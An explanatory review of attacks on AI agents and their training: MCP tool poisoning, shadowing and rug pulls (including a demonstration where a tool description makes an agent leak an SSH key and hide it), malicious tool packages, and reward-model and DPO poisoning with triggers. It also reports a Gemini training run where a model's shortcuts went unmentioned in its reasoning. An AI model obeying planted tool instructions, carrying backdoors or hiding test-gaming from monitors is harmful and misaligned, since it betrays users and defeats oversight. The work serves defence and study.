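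The researchers built this benchmark to exercise COBRA's own protections, so results on other tests matter more. In one of them, COBRA initially had only a list of the sites the agent was allowed to contact, and all 14 attacks that misused an allowed site succeeded. Once it had a description of each site's operations, it blocked all 14. Perhaps few websites will publish such descriptions. COBRA also made the agent less capable. With Claude Sonnet 5 doing both the planning and the reading, the agent completed 140 of 361 computer tasks, compared with 184 for an ordinary agent using the same model.

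### Who writes the policies and who approves the exceptions

CaMeL's designers acknowledged that users would have to write security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that asking this of ordinary users made him "deeply nervous".

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), and has added experimental support to GitHub's command-line coding assistant. Microsoft leaves most of the work to developers. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's output as trusted and public, which weakens security without causing any visible error. Labels can also be too coarse. GitHub's server marks everything in a private repository as trusted, including any malicious text that an employee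 has copied there from outside.

A model can write the policies instead. COBRA generates its constraints from the user's request and approved descriptions before it reads anything untrusted, so an injected web page can't influence them. The model can still make ordinary mistakes. Zingrillo and colleagues compared COBRA's constraints with their own in 30 cases and found 28 correct, one too strict and one that allowed an unauthorised operation.

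Some rules are hard to express because they depend on what the agent has already done, such as a rule that it may pay each invoice only once. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies as "temporally local" and adds policies in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

When a policy can't settle a case, the system usually asks the user. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Microsoft warns that routine approvals erode vigilance. Labels should reduce the number of questions, because the assistant can answer Priya without asking and stop only before replying to Marco. But the remaining questions may be hard to answer. For example, the user who asked for Bob's address might not recognise a false one.

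If a request lacks an important value that only untrusted data could supply, COBRA asks the user for it before starting. It did so for 20 of 22 incomplete requests and asked no unnecessary questions for 11 complete ones. In a follow-up test with simulated users, COBRA completed 10 of 11 tasks when the user typed in the missing value, and no attack succeeded. When the user instead told it to rely on the record on file, it stopped safely every time and completed none of the tasks. Completing a task therefore required the user to look up the missing value.

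## Tools that mislead the agent or are replaced by attackers

Even in a design like CaMeL, whoever writes a tool's description can influence the agent's plan, and whoever runs the tool controls what it does and what it reports back.

### How an agent learns about a tool

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A developer packages one or more tools as an MCP server, a program that runs on the user's computer or on a remote machine. The agent's application then exchanges messages with it:

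1. The application asks the server for its tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts.
2. The application puts this text in the model's context, next to the text from every other connected server.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the application adds to the context.

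An attacker who controls a server can interfere throughout, as the printer agent illustrates:

| What the attacker corrupts | Example |
|---|---|
| The description | A currency converter's description includes an instruction to buy gift cards |
| The choice of tool | The seller of B words the description of its price-comparison tool so that the model prefers it to others |
| The inputs to another tool | The converter's description changes the delivery address on every order |
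| The code | The purchasing tool orders B when the agent asked for A |
| The result | The comparison tool lists printer C as double-sided |

The Model Context Protocol specification leaves much of the protection to the application. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the application show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. It also lets a server change its list of tools over time. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so a malicious server can offer a tool with the same name as a trusted one.

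### Invariant Labs' demonstrations

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how to exploit this trust in descriptions and named the attack tool poisoning. The first demonstration in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) connected the coding agent Cursor to a tool that adds two numbers. The tool also accepted a text note, and its description contained instructions for the model to read two private files and copy their contents into the note. One file can hold passwords for other MCP servers, and the other was the user's SSH key, which can give access to remote computers. The description also included an instruction to hide the copying from the user by explaining the arithmetic instead. Cursor's agent complied, and the tool's owner received the contents of both files.

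Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed a simplified summary that left out the key, so the user approved what looked like a sum. Showing the full inputs would help if the user read them.

The second demonstration connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server. The malicious server again offered an adding tool, but its description now contained the claim that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email somebody, the agent sent the message to the attacker instead, without ever calling the adding tool. This attack, which Invariant Labs called shadowing, works because the model reads all the descriptions together and nothing prevents one tool's description from affecting how the model uses another tool.

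In a rug pull, a server offers a harmless tool description, waits for the user to approve it, and then replaces it with a malicious one. An application that asks for approval only at installation won't detect the change. If the new description changes how the agent uses another tool, which is called shadowing, the agent's log shows calls only to trusted tools, and the user would have to inspect the inputs to those calls to find anything wrong.

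### How often poisoned descriptions work

The demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but did not measure how often they succeed. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,348 test cases based on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each test case added a poisoned tool to a server's real tools and gave the agent an ordinary request. An attack counted as successful when the agent called a legitimate tool to follow the instructions in the poisoned tool's description.

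Across 20 model settings, the attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed an input to a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for attacks that triggered an extra call during a related task. The model may be less likely to notice a changed input because the call still fits the user's request.

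Wang and colleagues also tried instructions from an older benchmark of injections in tool results. Almost none of them worked when placed in a tool description. The model receives a tool result when it is deciding what to do next, but it has read the description beforehand, along with many others. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote their own attacks to specify when to act, what to do and a plausible reason for doing it.

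Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran a larger test with tools that actually executed. They combined 18 models, 12 frameworks (software for building agents) and 45 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs, but the rate varied enormously by model:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
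| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to exploit because they follow instructions better. This pattern doesn't hold consistently in the newer results. Anthropic's newer models resist attacks much better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer model does worse than its older one. Refusals have also become more common. Every model in MCPTox refused less than 3% of the time, whereas Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs (42%). In 4 of the 10 attacks that succeeded against Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection but made the call anyway.

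The low rates should be read with some caution. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time on MCPTox but 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, so the results depend heavily on the choice of test. They didn't measure whether the agents could complete the tasks without an attack, so a model that rarely uses its tools would look secure. They also used fixed scenarios based on published techniques, which developers may have trained their models to resist. They cite an automated attack, MCP-ITP, that succeeded 84.2% of the time in its own tests.

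The test server verifiably received the secret in only 12% of the successful attacks, but this figure probably understates the danger. In about half of the successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server with the attacker's address in the inputs. The researchers had built that tool only to record the call, but a real attacker's tool could have passed on whatever it received.

### Nobody checks the descriptions

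None of the 12 frameworks inspected tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in nine of them, between 23.4% and 26.1%. The rate was lower in Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a name. Its developers apparently did not intend this as a defence against poisoning, but other frameworks could easily copy it.

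Shaikh and Montaruli then built a simple scanner that looks for instructions, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of the nine mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as advising the model to use a newer version. The scanner missed instructions that resembled company policy or were in another language, and it couldn't detect attacks delivered through tool results. According to *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), ShareLock splits an instruction between several descriptions. A scanner that reads each description separately might miss this kind of attack.

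The researchers reported the problem to four organisations, all of which declined to treat it as a flaw in their software. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said applications should review tool calls. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset expect users to connect only to servers they trust. That expectation is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers, but less so for someone who finds a server in a public list and has no practical way to vet it.

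### Descriptions written to win selection

A description can serve an attacker without containing any instruction. When several tools could do a job, the model chooses between them largely by reading descriptions that the tools' own developers wrote. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes ToolHijacker, an attack that treats the wording as an optimisation problem. In a simplified form, the attacker chooses a description d for tool t to maximise

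(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ the model calls t for task Qᵢ, given d and the other descriptions ].

*A2M* (2026) measures the same share of tasks and also tests two other methods, the Attractive Metadata Attack and MPMA, which optimise tools' names and descriptions so that models prefer them. To make selection harmful, the researchers paired these descriptions with tool results written to serve the attacker's goal. The attack therefore has two conditions, much like PoisonedRAG's. The model must select the tool, and the tool's output must then have the intended effect.

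This is hard to police because honest tool developers also want models to choose their tools. The seller of printer B could truthfully describe its price-comparison tool as fast and up to date, and still omit printer A from the results. A scanner looking for instructions in that description would find none. An agent's developer can avoid competition between tools by giving the agent only one vetted tool for each job, but the agent then loses the flexibility that MCP is meant to provide.

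### Tools that return false results

Once the agent has called a tool, a false result can mislead it even if the result contains no suspicious text. MCP lets a server publish a schema for its results, and the application can reject a result with the wrong format. But if printer A costs $180, a result that lists it at $280 would still pass this check, because both prices are valid numbers.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested whether agents notice false tool results. They gave agents questions about small tables of data, such as which store had the highest revenue. When an agent called a tool, the tool computed the true result, but a program between the tool and the agent replaced it with a plausible false one. The program might multiply a total, attach the right revenue to the wrong store, or supply an outdated definition of a column. The table stayed unchanged, so the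 agent could still find the correct answer by checking it.

In the main test, the program falsified only the first suitable result in each run. The table shows results for an OpenAI GPT model on 118 tasks in three agent frameworks. The last column covers only runs in which the agent received a false result.

| Framework | Success with true results | Success when poisoned | Drop | Runs that received a false result | Gave the false answer without checking or questioning it |
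|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 86% | 38% |
| smolagents | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 74% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 86% | 27% |

The drops of 0.26 to 0.39 understate the effect of a false result, because in 14–26% of the runs the agent never received one. An agent's accuracy under normal conditions evidently did not predict whether it would question its tools.

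How often the agents checked depended on the kind of error. Tao and Yin counted a check only if the agent did something new to obtain relevant evidence, such as recomputing a total from the original rows. Across nine combinations of model and framework, agents checked in 67% of runs after receiving outdated documentation and in 44% after receiving misleading retrieved evidence. They checked in only 17–21% of runs after receiving a wrongly scaled total, a swapped ranking or a swapped label, apparently because the clean format gave them little reason to look again.

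The researchers then tried three ways of running the agent twice, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks:

| Method | Success when poisoned | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.89 | 17 seconds |
| Two ordinary runs, keeping the second answer | 1.00 | 36 seconds |
| Second run checks the first answer | 0.90 | 34 seconds |
| Second run checks the first answer, with a checklist in both runs | 0.97 | 40 seconds |

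Trying again worked best, though the ranking of the three methods is uncertain. When people judged a sample of 20 tasks, they scored the plain checking method at 1.00, whereas the automatic scorer had given it 0.80. Two ordinary runs beat one in both sets of scores.

The retry was easy because the program falsified only one result, so the second run could get the true one by asking again. A follow-up experiment on 24 questions isolated this effect. When the second stage had clean evidence, an ordinary retry was correct in 48 of 48 attempts and a review of the first answer in 47 of 48. When the program falsified all the relevant evidence, both scored 0 out of 48. A check therefore depends on the evidence it obtains, and telling the agent to be careful cannot make up for false results.

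Retrying is thus a reasonable remedy for a tool that occasionally makes a mistake, but not for a compromised tool that gives the same false answer every time. In another test, the program falsified every result of the targeted kind. The agents, all using two runs, checked in at least 90% of the runs that received a false result, but in 3–38% of those runs, depending on the task and method, they checked and still gave the false answer. They often recovered because other calls, such as reading the original rows, could still return true data. If an attacker controlled the agent's only access to the table, the agent could not recover this way.

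The tables were small and mostly synthetic, so the rates may not apply to large business databases. The finding about evidence should generalize better, because an agent cannot recover the facts when every source available to it misstates them.

### Attacks on the supply chain

Criminals have already distributed malicious tools to real users. The package postmark-mcp, on the public code registry npm, let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server, according to Koi, the security company that discovered the malicious code. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. Postmark said the package impersonated it and that it had not previously published an MCP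 server on npm.

This attack used the execution route. The tool sent the email the agent requested, and the confirmation was true but incomplete. The model had read no malicious instruction, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped.

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day, but acknowledged that this was a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that 20% were in active use. ThaiCERT gives a total of about 1,643 downloads, and many may have come from automated systems, so the real number of victims could be much smaller.

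Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and often code for particular tasks, have the same weakness. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to the copies to steal credentials. Zenity Labs, which investigated, found one family of these copies with 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims may be lower, since some users may have downloaded a copy while it was still harmless and never updated it.

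In a third case, the attack didn't require the agent to use a tool. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro described two MCP servers on GitHub that claimed to check users' points on cryptocurrency exchanges. The servers installed malware as soon as the agent's application started them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). One program stole data, and another hijacked the clipboard to divert cryptocurrency payments. The attackers' 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February, though not necessarily all through these servers. Asking the user to approve each tool call offered no protection because the malware ran before the first call, as The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) confirms.

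### What each kind of assurance establishes

Security teams can borrow several protections from ordinary software. The table shows what each establishes and how it would have applied to postmark-mcp.

| Protection | What it establishes | Effect on postmark-mcp 1.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who published the tool, and that it is unaltered | None for users who accepted the developer's own signature |
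| Version pinning | That the same release runs each time | Protected anyone who stayed on an earlier version |
| Registry listing | Where to get the tool, and which account published it | None, since npm listed the package |
| Component inventory | Which tools and versions an organisation uses | Would show who had to remove it |
| Sandbox | Which files and networks the code can reach | Little, because an email tool has to send email |
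| Least privilege | Which actions the tool's permissions allow | Could block the copies if the permissions restricted recipients |
| Cross-checking | Whether separate evidence agrees with the tool | Email logs could reveal the extra recipient |

**Signing.** To sign a tool, the publisher computes a hash of its file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file is altered, and signs the hash with a private key. Users verify the signature with the matching public key. This proves who published the tool and that it is unaltered, but the tool can still be malicious. A signature could have exposed the fake Postmark package only to users who knew to expect Postmark's key.

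Proof of who published a release also depends on the publishing system. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes a weakness in a system that npm uses to verify publishers. Even a trustworthy publisher can make mistakes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's official MCP server for the code-management program Git had flaws that let an attacker run commands through a tool's inputs, which could be supplied by prompt injection, among other ways. Anthropic fixed the flaws in December 2025, but a signature on the earlier version would have been valid.

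Invariant Labs recommends pinning both the server's version and a hash of each tool's description, so that the application can detect a rug pull. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of the servers with several versions had changed what they advertised, and two in five had done so silently. Most of these changes are presumably harmless updates, so an alarm at every change would often be false.

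Pinning an MCP server's version may not pin the code it depends on. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by the security company Corelight. One pinned server ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks, because the launcher fetched fresh copies whenever it rebuilt the server. Corelight then froze five servers using lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package. Nothing changed in 457 launches over two weeks. But frozen code misses security updates. In one frozen server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

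Even a lock file can't control a server that runs on somebody else's machine. The server's owner can change the code but keep the description identical, so the hash still matches. For tools whose code is available, a system called TRUSTDESC generates the description from the code, as *Weighing the Envelope* explains. An accurate description of postmark-mcp 1.0.16 would have mentioned the blind copies.

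A registry could review tools before listing them, but *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company OX found no such vetting across 15,465 public MCP servers. Some of the servers relied on expired domain names, so anyone who registered one of those names could potentially answer requests meant for the original server. A long download history doesn't replace vetting, since postmark-mcp had 15 harmless versions before it turned malicious.

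An inventory helps most after somebody discovers an attack. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm, but the copies on users' computers kept working, so each organisation had to find its own copies. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that applications have no standard file listing their MCP servers, which makes this search difficult. The most common filename appeared in only 30.7% of the projects that used a configuration file. The study also found no vulnerability database for MCP servers. General databases partly fill this gap. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) records postmark-mcp because it was an npm package, but a server that runs only on a remote machine has no package to record.

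An inventory also needs to include indirect dependencies. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) found 3,413 agent skills that depended on Axios, a widely used package that attackers had compromised. Of these, 98% relied on it only through another component, so a list of what each skill directly installs would not have included Axios.

**Sandboxes and least privilege.** A sandbox runs a tool's code in an isolated environment with access only to chosen files and network addresses. It could have stopped the fake cryptocurrency servers from taking data from the rest of the computer. But it does not change the text the tool sends to the model. In Invariant Labs' first demonstration, the adding tool never opened the SSH key. The agent read the file with its own permissions and passed its contents to the tool, so a sandbox around the tool alone would not have helped.

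Least privilege means giving the agent and each of its tools only the permissions their jobs require. An agent that cannot read SSH keys cannot leak them, however convincing a misleading tool description is. Some developers grant far more. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined configurations for coding agents and found 67 that allowed unrestricted commands or broad use of programs that can run them. Least privilege cannot stop every misuse, because an attacker can exploit permissions the agent needs, such as permission to send email for its user. Limiting which data the agent may send to which recipient requires the data-flow policies described in the last section.

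Cross-checking a tool's results against other sources is the only protection here that directly tests whether a particular result is accurate. It works only if the sources are independent. In Tao and Yin's experiments, every check relied on the same source files, so no number of checks would have caught an error in those files. To check an action, the agent needs a record that the tool does not control. A bank's card statement, for example, would show what the purchasing tool charged even if the tool's confirmation was false, though probably only after the order had gone through.

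## Reward models corrupted during training

Checking a second catalogue can reveal a false price, but it is harder to check whether one answer is better than another. Many systems leave that judgement to a reward model, an evaluator trained on people's preferences. Developers use reward models to train the language model before release and to choose among candidate answers while the system runs. Someone who corrupts the preference data can therefore influence the system without touching its documents or tools.

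### From preferences to a policy

Training starts with comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt x and two answers, and marks the better one, y_w, and the worse one, y_l. The reward model R gives each answer a score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers y_w is

σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the function in SecAlign's formula. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Training adjusts R to minimise the average of the loss

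−log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)).

If R scores the better answer 2 points higher, σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If an attacker swaps the two labels, the loss on that pair rises to 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards the attacker's order. Correct labels on similar pairs counteract this. When a share f of the labels on identical comparisons is reversed, the loss is lowest at a score difference of log((1 − f)/f). With f = 5%, the difference is still 2.9 points in favour of the better answer. Scattered reversals therefore weaken a preference, but they reverse it only if they make up more than half of the labels on that comparison.

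The developer then trains the language model, called the policy at this stage, to write answers that R scores highly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, give the usual objective as maximising the average of

R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model before this stage, KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 1, if one answer scores 2 points higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 7.4. In practice, developers often use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has the policy generate answers, scores them with R and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

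*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that faults in the reward model reach the policy even when nobody planted them.

### Reversing a preference with a trigger

Since a few reversed labels cannot outvote the honest ones, an attacker can look for prompts on which there are no honest ones. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to the end of each, and marks the more harmful answer as better. Let y_w be the answer that honest annotators prefer. The attack succeeds on the reward model if

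R(x, y_w) > R(x, y_l), but

R(x + trigger, y_w) < R(x + trigger, y_l).

The first inequality means that the reward model behaves normally in ordinary tests, and the second means that it reverses its preference whenever the secret word appears. Both can hold because the attacker's examples may be a tiny share of the whole dataset but are the only ones that contain the word, so f is 100% among examples with the word.

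Rando and Tramèr simulated this with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, on about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the harmless answer higher.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
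| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, or 212 of them, the trigger lowers the reward model's accuracy to 42.5%, not far from the 50% expected from random guessing. Completely reversing the clean model's 73% accuracy would give 27%, and the poisoned model comes close to that only when about 5% of the comparisons are poisoned. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changes, so a developer who tested the model on ordinary comparisons would see nothing wrong.

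### Why the policy is harder to corrupt

After one pass of PPO, the backdoor appeared in the policy only when at least 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, ten times the amount that corrupted the reward model. The larger language model was no more resistant than the smaller one.

Part of the reason is that the attacker loses control after the first stage, where they choose which answer gets the good label. In the second stage, the policy writes its own answers and the reward model labels them. If a fairly harmless policy almost never writes a harmful answer, the corrupted reward model has few harmful answers to reward. Triggered prompts are also rare in this stage, at 0.5%, or one in 200, and a weakly reversed preference offers only a small gain when one appears.

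Rando and Tramèr's other runs suggest that the strength of the reversal matters as well as the number of exposures. Two passes with 3% poison created a weaker backdoor than a single pass with 5%, even though the policy was trained on more triggered prompts in total. An attack limited to requests about murder also worked at 3%, though it generalised poorly to other topics.

They considered 5% "likely impractical" for a real attacker, but their other assumptions favored the attacker. One person both wrote the prompt and ranked the answers, the developer reused the same prompts for PPO, and nobody checked the labels. The models are also old and fairly small, so the 5% figure is better evidence of a gap between the two stages than of a safety margin for current models.

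### RankPoison and the close calls

An annotator who can only rank answers has no way to add a secret word. Wang and colleagues designed RankPoison for this case, with the aim of making a model's answers longer, which costs money when a service charges by length. Their method selects comparisons to reverse in three steps:

1. Find the comparisons in which the preferred answer is the shorter one.
2. Score both answers with a clean reward model, and keep the comparisons where the scores are closest, up to 25% of the training set.
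3. Among these, reverse the ones with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the training set.

The second step makes the attack harder to detect. Reversing a preference label when the two responses are nearly tied teaches the reward model little about safety and looks like ordinary disagreement between annotators.

After PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, answers were longer than the clean model's on 73% of prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. Reversing randomly chosen comparisons from step 1 produced longer answers on only 57% of prompts. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell by one percentage point. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, an increase of about a third, though Wang and colleagues describe the effect on safety as slight.

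RankPoison succeeded without a trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, partly because its aim of producing longer responses hardly conflicts with the honest labels. Annotators were judging harmlessness, and many of their choices implied no preference about length. The method requires a clean reward model and access to the whole dataset. A single annotator would have neither, so the more realistic attacker is someone who can edit the dataset after annotation.

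### Removing the second stage

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so poisoned labels affect the policy directly. It uses the same loss as SecAlign, with β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) serving as the reward.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to plant a backdoor this way. The figure depends on which examples the attacker picks. They trained a clean copy of the model, then found the comparisons in which it most strongly favoured the better answer and reversed those. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with 0.5% selected examples and 2.26 with 0.5% random ones. With 4% random examples, it scored 3.43. After two passes, it scored 2.09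 with the 0.5% selection, barely above the 1.99 for a random choice.

Attackers could poison less than 4–5% of the data under DPO only because they used knowledge of the model to choose which examples to poison. That knowledge transferred badly between models. The best examples to poison for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for two other models, which shared 22% with each other. An attacker who can't train a copy of the target would probably have to go back to choosing examples at random.

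Without a trigger, the same approach required poisoning much more of the data. Poisoning 25% of the data with selected examples had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random, presumably because every unpoisoned harmlessness label now worked against the attack.

### Triggers that generalise

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that is triggered when a user makes a violent request and sounds angry. A secret trigger word works only for people who know it, but this attack is meant to make the model give harmful answers to users who have never heard of the attack.

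GREAT tries to cover the whole range of angry sentences, because memorising a few would not achieve this. Dutta and colleagues generated 4,700 angry sentences with GPT-4.1, converted each to a vector, and reduced the vectors to the ten directions along which they varied most. They then clustered the sentences, took the sentence nearest each cluster's centre, attached these sentences to violent prompts, and reversed the labels. They mostly trained with DPO. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.1.

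| Poison | Trigger from training | New angry sentence | Normal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, one secret word | 71% | 48% | 24% |
| 1%, GREAT with 100 sentences | 69% | 72% | 24% |
| 10%, one secret word | 87% | 51% | 28% |
| 10%, 2,000 random angry sentences | 83% | 63% | 28% |
| 10%, GREAT with 2,000 sentences | 86% | 86% | 28% |

GREAT outperformed random sentences, which shows that the choice of examples matters, and the attack remained mostly effective on topics that the training sentences did not cover. But models poisoned with one secret word also gave harmful answers to about half of the angry requests that did not contain the word. Much of the 86% may therefore reflect how weakly these models resist angry, violent requests in general. A model that answers 28% of normal prompts harmfully would also have trouble passing a safety review, even without a backdoor.

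The attack also worked with PPO. With 1% of the data poisoned, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 66% of requests with new angry sentences and to 22% of normal prompts. Rando and Tramèr had needed to poison 5%. Their backdoor was meant to work on any topic, while GREAT's covers only violent requests, and the two groups measured success differently. Even so, the result is another reason not to rely on the 5% figure.

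### Downloaded reward models

A developer who downloads a finished reward model inherits any tampering by its publisher. Rando and Tramèr released a set of poisoned reward models for research. Accuracy stayed flat in their results, so a standard accuracy test would not identify one of these models if it were unlabelled. A publisher who controls the weights can also poison as much of the training data as they like, so the 5% limit does not apply to them.

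The danger depends on how the developer uses the downloaded reward model. Suppose the trigger is a rare word and the developer trains a policy on their own prompts. The word never comes up, so the reward model never reverses its preference and the policy doesn't learn the backdoor. If the developer instead uses the reward model in a running system to pick the best of N answers, it receives each user's prompt directly. An attacker who includes the word can then make the system select the worst candidate, though only from the answers the language model wrote. A trigger like GREAT's would be dangerous in both uses, because ordinary prompts already contain it.

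### A corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn at all when its reward signal may be wrong. In their model, each state s of the world has a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent observes only

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. An attacker, a broken sensor or a programming mistake could all produce C. The agent's regret is the true reward it misses, compared with the best possible behaviour.

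Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward between 0 and 1 and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, an agent spends t steps choosing between states A and B, and observes a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. In one world the observations are true. In the other, corruption has swapped them, and B is the good state. Both worlds look identical to the agent, so it must spend the same share q of its time in A in each. It loses (1 − q)t in the first world and qt in the second, and one of these is at least t/2. The most any agent could lose is t. More intelligence or data does not help, for the same reason that no method could tell six malicious product pages from six honest ones by their text alone.

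Independent sources of reward information can solve this problem. In the ordinary setting, the only evidence about a state's reward comes from that state, so the agent can't check a corrupted reward against anything else. Everitt and colleagues also considered "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state's reward while it is in another. If at most q states are corrupt and more than 2q different states provide information about s, most of the reports are correct and the agent can work out Ṙ(s). A single source that the agent knows to be reliable would also be enough.

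The trigger attack works even though human preference labels look decoupled, with annotators judging answers from outside the conversation. Thousands of honest people may have contributed to the dataset, but the attacker supplies every report about triggered prompts, so the majority condition fails for those prompts.

### An accidental penalty at Google

This kind of corruption can happen without an attacker. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Google had good reason to penalize shortcuts, since a model that games its tests hasn't done the task.

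Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

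These figures imply that 11 of every 100 shortcuts were silent at the start. If the 26% increase holds for all shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and about 46 of them were silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone monitoring the vocabulary would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased the shortcuts themselves, which might have become more common anyway as the model learned what its tests rewarded. The faulty evaluator also weakened monitoring, because the penalty made the model's written reasoning less informative, even though nobody altered the monitor.

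### Checking labels and reward models

Auditing the data works well against the crudest attack. A developer with a trusted reward model can check whether the model disagrees with the labels unusually often when a particular word appears. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, one odd word would have appeared in 212 comparisons, nearly all with reversed labels. A search for harmful prompts would not have singled out these comparisons, because safety datasets contain such prompts by design.

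The same audit should also catch many of the examples that Pathmanathan and colleagues selected. They chose comparisons on which a clean model was most confident, which makes the attack efficient but also makes the reversed labels easier to detect. RankPoison instead picks comparisons in which a clean reward model scores the two responses almost equally, so the audit would tend to miss them.

Looking for the triggers themselves has similar limits. Adding the secret word raised a text's perplexity by 59%, while adding one of GREAT's sentences raised it by only 2.7%, and each of those sentences appeared only two to four times. Dutta and colleagues tried six existing defences on a small Llama model. Without a defence, new angry sentences produced harmful answers 76% of the time. Five of the defences left the rate at 70% or higher, and the best, which merges the poisoned model's weights with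 those of other models, reduced it to 53%. GPT-5.2 audited the training data better when its instructions described the trigger more exactly, but developers rarely know in advance to look for anger.

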